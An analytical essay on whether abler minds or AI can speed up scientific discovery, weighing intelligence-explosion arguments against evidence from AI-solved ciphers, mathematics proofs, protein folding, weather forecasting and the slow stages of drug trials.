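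Some discoveries might have waited much longer without one person, and general relativity is probably the strongest candidate. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had come close to special relativity by 1905, but nobody seems to have been working independently of Einstein towards a theory of gravity based on curved space and time. The mathematician David Hilbert reached similar equations in November 1915, but he was not an independent discoverer, because Einstein had lectured on the subject in Göttingen a few months earlier. Physicists sometimes guess, though nobody can check this, that the theory would have taken decades longer without Einstein.

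Srinivasa Ramanujan may also have brought a discovery forward. In a 1920 letter to G. H. Hardy, he described some strange mathematical series that he called mock theta functions. Mathematicians studied them for eight decades before Sander Zwegers explained in 2002 how they fit into a wider theory. It's hard to believe that anyone else would have written down the same series in the 1920s.

Making a discovery decades early does not always speed up science, though. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but hardly anyone used his results before other botanists arrived at the same laws independently in 1900. Genetics therefore began at about the time it would have begun without him.

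Sudden deaths provide more systematic evidence about what an exceptional scientist contributes. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while active. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. But Azoulay and colleagues (2019) later found that after a leading scientist died, people who had never worked with that scientist published more in the field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. An eminent researcher can apparently help some colleagues and discourage others who have new ideas.

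### Beyond the human range

None of this evidence covers minds much abler than the best human ones. François Chollet, an AI researcher, expects the gains from greater intelligence to flatten out. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, in which Alex Towell disputes Chollet's argument, quotes his description of intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio describes how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge it can apply to new situations. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because polishing a nearly round ball hardly changes it.

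The existence of a bound is not very controversial, since Solomonoff induction is one version of it. But Chollet's argument holds only if people are also close to the bound, and if their notebooks and computers make up for most of what they lack in memory and speed. Experiments with ideal observers suggest that people are close to the bound in some simple tasks but far from it in others. These experiments did not test how well people think of new theories.

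Towell's best objection is that a person can consider only about seven quantities at a time, and so may miss a pattern that involves all 500 quantities stored in a notebook. Scientists do use computers to find such patterns, which partly answers the objection, but then a person no longer does much of the reasoning. Even if human minds already learned as much as possible from each observation, there would still be room for more minds and faster ones, because the bound limits only how much a mind learns from each observation.

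Chollet also argues from history. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he claims that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He explains in the interview *François Chollet* that speeding up one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This argument needs a reliable measure of progress, but the Moore's law example shows that the same history can look like rapid growth or falling productivity, depending on the measure. The argument also assumes that whatever slowed a growing population of human scientists would slow abler minds too. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar assumption. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he uses the 18-fold fall in chip research productivity as evidence against explosive growth in machine intelligence.

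Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the returns to intelligence as an open question whose answer depends on how much of each improvement can be reinvested. Suppose an AI makes an improvement of one unit, which lets it find another k units, then k², and so on. If k is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), which is 2 units when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k stays at or above 1, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky calls the outcome a "fizzle" when k is below 1, "combustion" when it is slightly above 1, and an "explosion" when it is far above 1 and each round is quick.

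He takes k from nuclear physics, where it is the number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, because the reaction could not grow without some neutrons that came out only after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of research also depends on how long each round takes. An AI that could improve itself by rewriting only its software might complete many rounds in a day, while one that needed a new chip factory for each round would take years per round.

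Expecting an explosion therefore requires assuming that k stays well above 1 and that most rounds need no slow physical work. Yudkowsky's main evidence that k is high comes from human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to produce. He admits that this is a great simplification. The evidence also concerns how hard it is to build better minds, and we can infer little from it about how quickly those minds would make discoveries in fields such as biology.

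A post on Princeton's CITP blog shows how easily different assumptions rule out runaway growth in machine intelligence. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power to make steady gains in strength. If designing better machines is similar, so that intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it will grow roughly as T × log T over time T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

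In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that small gains in ability need not have small effects on the world. Branwen accepts that many problems get rapidly harder as they get bigger, but argues that good approximations are often enough and that slight advantages accumulate. For example, a chess program rated 3358 should score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. If draws are ignored, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

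Many of Branwen's examples are contests, such as horse races and the stock market, where being slightly better than a rival is enough to win the whole prize. The Olympiad medallists who later won Fields Medals were also in a contest. But being better than rivals is not enough to make a discovery, and reaching a theory first does not make it any closer to the truth. So the argument applies to discovery only if advantages accumulate even without an opponent.

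Abler researchers can bring discoveries forward when a task has many steps that all have to go right. If a project has ten steps and a researcher gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole project succeeds 35% of the time. At 95% a step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. After that there is less left to gain, as Chollet would predict, because even a perfect researcher could only raise the project's success rate from 90% to 100%. But improvements beyond 99% that hardly matter for short projects make much longer ones possible. A project with 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time at 99% a step, and 90% of the time at 99.9%.

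This works best where the steps consist only of reasoning, as in a long mathematical proof. In a laboratory, some steps fail because nobody knows how a cell or a material will behave, and greater care can't make those steps succeed more often until somebody finds out. If one of the 100 steps is a guess with a 50% chance of being right, the project has at most a 50% chance of success, however well the researcher does the other 99.

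## What has AI found in evidence that people already had?

AI is a better test of what extra thought can achieve than the Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after 1991, for whom universities had no extra posts. If a new model solves a problem that people had failed to solve with the same evidence, the problem needed better thinking, or just more of it. Such cases show which kinds of problem can be solved when only the thinking improves, but not how many such problems remain, since failures are seldom reported.

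### Old ciphers

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. In October 2026 he said that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). In February, AI was still failing at much easier puzzles. Tomokiyo's blog, Cryptiana (2026), described one in which a 36-digit number factors into 2⁵ × 3¹⁴ × 5⁹ × 7⁷ × 11¹³ × 13¹. The exponents spell ENIGMA if A is 1, B is 2 and so on, but the AI didn't find the word.

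The best-known solved cipher is an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals about troop positions. Carter Church, an engineer with little knowledge of code-breaking, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, and the model deciphered the letter in about six hours. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) points out that the model both transcribed the symbols and broke the code, which are normally jobs for different specialists.

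A patient expert could probably have read the letter decades ago, so we can infer little about the cipher's difficulty from the 217-year wait. The Straits Times estimates that the work might have taken weeks without digital tools. Church said that "what AI mostly brings is persistence" and explained that historians have more important problems to solve.

A researcher at Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, spent months trying to get models to solve an important cipher, without a verified success. *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 then produced a solution to a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. But a reader soon posted a link to a document disputing the solution.

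That cipher is only two lines long, and short ciphers may have no single answer, as the mathematician Claude Shannon explained in 1949. In the simplest kind of cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. This allows 26!, or about 2⁸⁸, keys, so finding the right one takes about 88 bits of information. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that it carries only about 1.5. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, helps a code-breaker rule out keys, so the message needs at least 88/3.2, or about 28, letters. A shorter message usually has several sensible readings, and no amount of intelligence can show which one the sender meant. Ciphers with more possible keys need longer messages.

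This is the identifiability problem again, and it probably explains why some ciphers remain unsolved. Tomokiyo expects a few to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data. Cryptiana also describes a cipher that may have been too short to solve by analysis and was solved when somebody found a second letter.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians need hardly any observations, so their progress depends mainly on thinking. Until the autumn of 2026, however, AI had mostly solved problems that few people had tried. Tao told Patel that AI had helped to solve about 50 of the 1,100 or so problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left. Almost none of the 50 had any published work on them. A typical solution combined an obscure technique with a result from another paper, much as Swanson had combined research on fish oil and Raynaud's disease. In systematic trials, AI solved only 1–2%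 of problems.

That interview took place before the results in the table, which experts had wanted for decades.

| Question | Open since | Answered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem: can the equations for flowing fluids break down? | 1934 | September, by OpenAI |
| Unique Games Conjecture: are many optimisation problems hard to solve even approximately? | 2002 | October, by OpenAI |
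| Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture: is there a limit to quantum computers' advantage on random inputs? | 2009 | November, by an AI |
| Riemann hypothesis: how irregular are the prime numbers? | 1859 | 20 November, by Levent Alpöge with Claude |
| VP ≠ VNP: are some algebraic expressions impossible to compute efficiently? | 1979 | 23 November, by Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| Minimum spanning tree: can a method without random choices find the cheapest network in linear time? | 1980s or earlier | 23 November, by three computer scientists with GPT-6.2 Astra |
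| Matrix multiplication: how fast can it be? | 1969 | 24 November, by OpenAI |

Neglect can't explain why these problems had stayed open. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. The hypothesis implies, for example, that a standard formula for the number of primes below a trillion is off by at most about 1.1 million, or 0.003%. As late as August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had made progress only on a related question.

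Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, contributed a great deal himself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasts these months of guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The same article quotes a number theorist who says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. So for much of the 167 years, a proof depended on mathematics that had yet to be developed, just as general relativity depended on Riemann's geometry.

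The matrix result corrected a mistaken belief about how fast matrices can be multiplied. The time needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows as n^ω. With the method taught in schools, ω is 3, so doubling n takes 2³, or 8, times as much work. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes only 7 times as much. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that ω was 2. In fact ω is exactly 9/4, so doubling n takes at least about 4.8 times as much work. Pooling those experts' opinions would only have made the wrong answer look more certain, as with the students' guesses about pharaohs.

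Computer scientists had already come even closer to the spanning-tree result. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had published a method that they proved to be as fast as any that works by comparing costs, although they couldn't say how fast that was. The new result shows that linear time is possible, which means the 2002 method had been running in linear time for 24 years without anyone knowing. This makes little practical difference, since earlier methods were already very nearly linear. But researchers are already building on this kind of work. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on a related problem, cited the result within about a week.

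Two companies proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports the limit each company proved on how efficient a computation can be. Anthropic's limit is slightly stronger, which suggests that the companies' proofs were separate and that a second developer's models could match what the first's had done.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 major results in OpenAI's October release, which would be a success rate of about 9% on the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given its model. Tao's earlier figure was 1–2%. The problem sets differed, so the comparison is loose, but existing mathematics had not grown nearly enough in those few months to explain such a jump.

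### Checking and understanding

Tao told Patel that AI had made generating ideas almost effortless, so checking them had become the bottleneck. A scientist can now get thousands of theories about a problem, some good and many terrible, and journals were already struggling with the number of AI-written submissions.

In mathematics, the autumn's results changed part of this. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take over four years to read at three minutes a page, eight hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after one day. Volunteers confirmed that it proved the right statement and ran it through several independent checking programs. AI can also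 help people check human work faster. When a mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis on 20 November, readers using AI found problems in it within hours, according to Torres.

Understanding what AI finds is still slow. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. One example is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards one for many years, told Aaronson relied on "some alien craziness" and was impossible to read without AI's help. She still thinks there may be a more natural proof.

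The medallists' objection concerns what mathematics is for, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that these problems needed more thought rather than more data. But it may be relevant to how fast mathematics advances. Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof, and many published results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis are now fully proved. But they can't apply a new technique to other problems until somebody has extracted it from the proof. AI might do that. When Tao gave the interview, he thought models were bad at building on partial progress because each new session began with no memory of the last.

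### Protein structures

AI has also succeeded in fields that depend on observation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades biologists tried to predict the shape from the sequence. They compared their methods in a contest called CASP, using structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had a median score of just under 60 out of 100 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020.

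Both versions of AlphaFold learned from structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by the spring of 2018, so new structures can't explain the improvement. AlphaFold 2 also used more computing power and a larger collection of protein sequences, but most of the improvement probably came from its redesigned neural network, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

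The archive of about 140,000 structures that laboratories had deposited since 1971 was just as necessary. Replacing them would cost about $14 billion, based on a common estimate of roughly $100,000 each. AlphaFold 2 also compares the sequences of related proteins from many species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together in the folded protein. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when a protein had fewer than about 30 known relatives.

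A better method might have worked with less data. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) built a copy of AlphaFold 2 called OpenFold and trained versions of it on random samples of the archive. A version trained on 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, did nearly as well as one trained on all of them. Even with 1,000 chains, OpenFold slightly outperformed the first AlphaFold. The archive had 10,000 structures by about 2000, so biologists may have had enough structures twenty years before AlphaFold 2. But they had far fewer sequences then and much weaker computers, and AlphaFold 2's designers had been able to test their ideas on the whole archive.

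AlphaFold 2 was trained on results from nearly fifty years of laboratory work, and can now predict many protein structures in minutes. It resembles the scenario Kelly criticised only in its speed.

### Hurricanes

Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, AFP reported in November 2026. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) found that weather forecasts in general had been improving by about a day per decade, thanks to better satellites, computers and methods. If hurricane forecasts had been improving at a similar pace, the model's one-day gain equals about ten years of earlier progress.

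When DeepMind released an early version of the model in June 2025, it said it had used two sets of training data. One was a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather over the whole Earth. The other recorded the paths, sizes and wind speeds of nearly 5,000 storms from the previous 45 years. Other forecasters already had access to such records, so they had not been using all the information in them.

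The model still depends on people's thinking and measurements. To make a reanalysis, meteorologists feed old observations into a conventional forecasting program, which uses the laws of physics to fill the gaps. The model therefore learned partly from physics that people already knew. Each forecast also has to start from new observations of the atmosphere, and chaos limits how far ahead any model can forecast.

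### Could an AI have discovered relativity?

A model can predict storms or protein shapes without finding a new theory. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a direct test of whether a model can find one. Researchers would train a model only on text written up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The cut-off date affects what the test would show. By 1911 Einstein had published the equivalence principle and predicted that gravity bends light, so a 1911 cut-off would leave his first steps toward general relativity in the training data. A cut-off at the end of 1905 would make the test much harder, though the data would still include special relativity, Riemann's geometry and the problem of Mercury's orbit.

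Researchers have begun to build such models. A group at the universities of Zurich and Cologne trained a family called Ranke-4B on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cut-off dates starting in 1913. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on about 400 times as much text. Michael Hla trained another small model on writing from before 1900 and gave it the results of famous experiments. It sometimes suggested that light comes in definite quantities of energy, but Hla thought it was too small to reason properly.

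Failure by models of this size means little, because models trained on similarly small amounts of modern text don't do original physics either. An apparent success could also mislead, because later editions of old books may contain modern notes. A person who knows the answer may also choose exactly the right experiments to describe, which was a large part of Einstein's work.

Researchers can run cleaner tests with simulated data. Vafa and colleagues, whose network predicted orbits without learning Newton's law of gravity, also tested general-purpose language models on orbits. These models had surely been trained on text about the law, but the forces they predicted didn't follow it either.

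Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues had more success in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They trained a network on thirty years of motion of the Sun, planets and larger moons, then used a second program to look for a formula that matched the forces the network had learned. The program found Newton's law of gravity, and the network also estimated the bodies' masses. But this network had a better starting point than Vafa's, and the researchers had supplied much of it. They had built in several assumptions, including Newton's second and third laws of motion and the idea that physics is the same in every direction. The data were also more informative than in Vafa's simulation, since real planets pull on one another.

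### Which problems gave way?

The historian Benjamin Breen has tried AI on unsolved problems in the history of science and on 17th-century letters. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), he suggests that models do best when experts have already identified the problem, the data are fully digitised, and a proposed answer can be clearly proved or disproved. The successes above mostly fit this description. For example, the wrong key to a long enough cipher produces gibberish, Lean rejects invalid proofs, CASP's organisers already have measured structures to compare predictions with, and a hurricane forecast can be checked within days.

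Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That would cover a great deal of science, but some tests take much longer than others. A computer can reject many faulty proofs a day, while a biologist testing a new theory of ageing may have to wait years for the animals in one experiment to grow old.

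Tests that are easy to run also help developers train models, because a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that pass. AI's recent record in mathematics therefore partly reflects how easy it is to train models in that field. Tao told Patel that nobody can score the long-term value of a new idea in the same way, because that value depends on what other people later do with the idea.

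Tomokiyo's list of ciphers is unusually good evidence about how often thinking is the bottleneck, because he compiled it before AI could solve them, so they weren't chosen to make AI look good. AI has since solved most of them. The list is a poor guide to science as a whole, though, because whoever wrote a cipher meant it to be readable with the right key, whereas the existing data on a disease may not contain its cause.

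## How far can thinking replace experiments?

When existing data don't contain the answer to a question, somebody has to collect more, but better thinking may reduce the number of experiments or the time each one takes. The article on the If Anyone Builds It website that drew on the history of general relativity also lists six ways to do this. A good reasoner could find the answer in old observations, think of a faster test, run many weak tests in parallel, combine several tests and separate the results afterwards, build faster apparatus, or prepare for several possible answers and skip the test. All six have precedents, but most work only under conditions that the article leaves out.

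### Old data, faster tests and several guesses

The idea behind the drug rentosertib came from existing data. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of untreated patients die within two or three years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company's software ranked possible drug targets using data from patients' tissue, scientific papers, and records of grants and trials. A protein called TNIK ranked first. Earlier research had linked TNIK to several processes that cause scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for this disease. As with fish oil and Raynaud's disease, this was a promising hypothesis that researchers still had to test.

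Battery researchers have found a faster way to test how many times a battery will recharge. Normally they have to wear the battery out, which can take months or years. In 2019 Kristen Severson, Peter Attia and their colleagues wore out 124 lithium-ion cells and trained a program to predict a cell's life from its first 100 charges, with an average error of about 9%. The next year they used such predictions to compare 224 ways of charging a battery quickly. This took 16 days instead of more than 500. But they had to run the first batch of cells until they wore out to learn which early signs predicted how long a cell would last.

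A faster test can mislead when nobody has checked it against the slower one. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A monitor showed within days that the drugs did this. But when researchers counted deaths in a trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

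Weak tests run in parallel are reliable together only if their errors are independent. In that case, if 100 tests each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Animal tests of stroke treatments seem to have shared a flaw. Many used young, healthy animals and treated them very soon after the stroke, so testing more drugs in the same way could not correct it. In 2006, Victoria O'Collins and her colleagues counted 1,026 stroke treatments that researchers had tried in the laboratory, of which 114 had gone on to trials in patients. Hardly any of those 114 helped, apart from drugs that dissolve or prevent blood clots.

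The article uses GPS as an example of preparing for several answers. Relativity predicts that a clock in orbit will run slightly faster than one on the ground. The test satellite launched in 1977 had a correction that engineers could switch on from the ground, rather than the two clocks the article describes, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The engineers left the correction off for about 20 days and found that the clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, close to the predicted 446.5. That is about 38 microseconds a day. Light travels 11 kilometres in that time, so the system would have been useless without the correction.

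The engineers therefore still ran the test, but they didn't have to wait for the answer before building the satellite. This works when there are only a few possible answers and one device can allow for all of them. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a doctor who can think of ten possible causes for an illness can't safely give the patient a drug for each one at the same time.

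### The Human Genome Project

Geneticists combined tests and built faster apparatus in the Human Genome Project, which is also the article's main historical example of people removing bottlenecks. The human genome has about three billion letters, and the machines of the 1990s could read only 500 or so at a time. Researchers could have read one piece, used its end to find the next, and so on, but that would have taken about six million steps in sequence. Instead they broke many copies of the DNA at random, read the fragments in any order and had a computer work out how they overlapped. (The public project first divided the genome into larger pieces whose order it knew.)

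If the fragments cover the genome c times on average, the share left unread is e^(−c), which is 37% when c is 1 and 0.03% when c is 8. The method involves reading the genome about eight times over, but many machines can work at once, so it replaces a long wait with extra measurement and computing.

The article is right that the Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. The project began in October 1990 with a 15-year plan and ended in April 2003, at a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. But the article is wrong that "most of the genome was mapped in the final two years". The project's scientists reported in 2001 that coverage of the genome had risen from about 10% to more than 90% in the roughly 15 months to mid-2000. They spent most of the last three years closing gaps and correcting errors.

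The true dates make the acceleration even more impressive, but it followed more than eight years of mapping and preparation. It also depended on more than thinking. New machines could read 96 samples at once with little human help, governments and charities paid for hundreds of them, and a private company, Celera, had announced in 1998 that it would sequence the human genome first.

The finished sequence also left out about 8% of the genome. Most of the missing DNA was repetitive, and a computer can't determine which of thousands of identical copies a short fragment came from. Scientists filled the gaps only in 2022, with machines that read tens of thousands of letters at a time.

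### What thinking cannot shorten

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took far less time to design than to test. Scientists in China released the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the vaccine's design two days later. American regulators authorised it in December, about nine months after the first volunteer had received a dose. Amodei thinks those nine months could have been cut to about two.

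But the main trial had to continue until enough of its 30,000 volunteers had caught the disease. The final analysis counted 196 cases, only 11 of them among people who had received the vaccine. Thinking harder about the vaccine would not have shortened the trial, because its length depended on how quickly volunteers became infected. Finishing sooner would have required recruiting more people or infecting volunteers deliberately.

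Experiments also depend on earlier ones, even when an AI designs the drug. Insilico's first compounds bound tightly to TNIK, but Ren and colleagues report that laboratory tests then showed that the compounds broke down quickly in liver extracts and hardly dissolved in water. The researchers needed those results to know what to redesign.

Confounding is a different obstacle, because it can make a huge data set uninformative. It occurs when a third factor affects both the supposed cause and its supposed effect. In the 1980s and 1990s, several large studies found that women who took hormones after the menopause had fewer heart attacks than women who didn't. A trial then assigned 16,608 women at random to take a common combination of hormones or a placebo. When it stopped in 2002, the women on hormones had about 29% more heart disease than those on the placebo.

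One likely reason is that women who chose to take hormones were wealthier and healthier to begin with. Suppose the pills have no effect on heart attacks, which affect 2% of wealthy women and 4% of poorer women. If 75% of the women who take the pills are wealthy but only 25% of the others are, the heart attack rate will be 2.5% among those who take them and 3.5% among those who don't. The pills will seem to prevent 29% of heart attacks, and adding data on a million more women won't change that. An analyst can correct for wealth, or any other difference between the groups, only if somebody recorded it.

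Thinking sometimes helps here because old data can contain accidental experiments. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, much as a trial assigns treatments. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and his colleagues reported that people born with certain faulty copies of a gene called PCSK9 had unusually low cholesterol and far fewer heart attacks. Companies developed drugs that block the protein made from this gene, and large trials later confirmed that the drugs prevent heart attacks. The trials were still necessary, but the genetic evidence gave much more reason to expect success.

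### One drug from target to approval

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial had received a dose. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase 2 trials look for early signs that it works, and Phase 3 trials measure its benefit in more patients. The table gives approximate dates for each stage and an estimate of what better thinking could shorten.

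| Stage | Dates | Length | What better thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the drug | 2019–2021 | 18 months | Most of it |
| Animal safety tests and preparation for trials | 2021–2022 | 1 year | Some of the preparation |
| Phase 1, in 78 healthy people | 2022–2023 | 1 year | Planning and recruitment |
| Phase 2a, in 71 patients for up to 12 weeks each | 2023–2024 | 1.5 years | Recruitment, but not the 12 weeks |
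| Analysis and preparation for Phase 3 | 2024–2026 | 2 years | Much of it, though regulators and investors also take time |
| Phase 3, in 320 patients for 52 weeks each, and approval | 2026 to about 2030 | 3–4 years (expected) | Recruitment and review, but not the 52 weeks |

If regulators approve the drug on that schedule, the whole process will have taken ten or eleven years. Ren and colleagues write that drug development can take more than a decade, so that total would not be unusually short, even with AI. If the software had designed the drug instantly, patients would get it only 18 months sooner.

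Biology accounts for only part of the remaining time. The two treatment periods add up to 64 weeks, and animal safety tests add some months. Most of the other years are spent finding patients, making the drug, raising money, analysing results and waiting for permission. Much of this could go faster without any new knowledge of lungs, but that depends on many organisations as well as on how well people think.

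The 52 weeks of rentosertib's Phase III trial will be hard to reduce, because the main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. This measure is given in 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese report of Insilico Medicine's notice. Nintedanib, an older drug for the same disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, also had 52-week trials (Wuyts, Kolb and colleagues, *First Data on Efficacy and Safety of Nintedanib*, 2016).

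A cleverer analysis of the Phase 2a results couldn't have replaced Phase 3. The trial split 71 patients equally among three dosing schedules and a placebo, or about 18 per group, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest single daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 less, a gap of about 119 millilitres. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 200 millilitres, the standard error of the gap is 200 × √(1/18 + 1/18), or about 67 millilitres. A useless drug would then produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about one trial in 13, and testing three schedules makes at least one such result more likely. With 160 patients per group, the standard error would be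 about 22 millilitres.

Better thinking could make trials smaller by producing better drugs. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs "barely work or ambiguously work", so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so testing a drug twice as effective takes only a quarter as many patients.

Safety is harder to establish in smaller trials. If none of 320 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be almost 1%. A one-year trial will also miss a harm that takes five years to appear, however well the drug works.

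### Better tests or more tests?

The If Anyone Builds It article observes that software engineers experiment constantly, whereas the builders of space probes try to get everything right before launch because mistakes are so expensive. Drug companies have the same incentive but succeed much less often. The trade group BIO reported in 2021 that 52% of drugs that entered Phase 1 went on to Phase 2, 29% of those went on to Phase 3, 58% of those reached an application for approval, and regulators approved 91% of those, so only about 8% of the drugs that entered Phase 1 were approved. Engineers can plan a probe in advance because they know the physical laws that govern it, but nobody understands the human body nearly as well.

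The cost of developing each new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists became able to make and test compounds much faster. Jack Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law. Scannell and Jim Bosley later argued in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that the decisive factor is predictive validity, which is how closely the results of a laboratory test or an animal experiment correlate with results in patients. In their model, raising that correlation by 0.1 can matter as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

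A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose a company tests N compounds and chooses the one with the best score. Its average quality in patients will be

quality = ρ × m(N),

where ρ is the correlation between the test and results in patients, and m(N) is how far the best of N scores usually lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For 1,000 compounds m is 3.24, and for 10,000 it is 3.85. If ρ is 0.5, testing 1,000 compounds gives a quality of 1.62 and testing 10,000 gives 1.93. Testing only 1,000 with a ρ of 0.6 gives 1.94, so the slightly better test is worth a tenfold increase in compounds.

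An AI that proposes ten times as many compounds may therefore achieve less than one that finds a slightly better test. But it is hard to know which test is better without data from patients. To distinguish a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.5 with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 190 drugs with known results in people, far more than exist for most diseases.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests may also fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Bacteria in a dish predict fairly well whether an antibiotic will cure an infection, so companies found many antibiotics quickly and moved on to other diseases. The diseases that still lack good treatments tend to be those with poor tests, such as Alzheimer's. This is a hypothesis, and they didn't measure how the validity of real tests had changed over time.

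In 2026 Andreas Bender, Scannell and others found that raising the success rate of clinical trials, especially in Phase 2, would help drug development more than equivalent improvements elsewhere. David Shaywitz, one of the group, summarises their paper in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). Based on BIO's figures, doubling Phase 2 success would cut the number of drugs that companies must test in people for each approval from about 13 to 6. Yet much AI research concentrates on finding molecules that bind to a target, because good data on binding are plentiful.

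### A growing backlog of ideas

If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, scientists should be noticing it by now. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked into this in *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They analysed about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, listed more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and surveyed scientists in the United States and Britain. They conclude that bottlenecks are moving towards physical experiments and validation.

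Of the 637 scientists in the survey, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the previous two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, warns that the online panels used to recruit the scientists may have included too many frequent users of AI. A larger sample from the same panels would reduce the sampling error on the 44%, which is about four percentage points, but would not remove any such bias.

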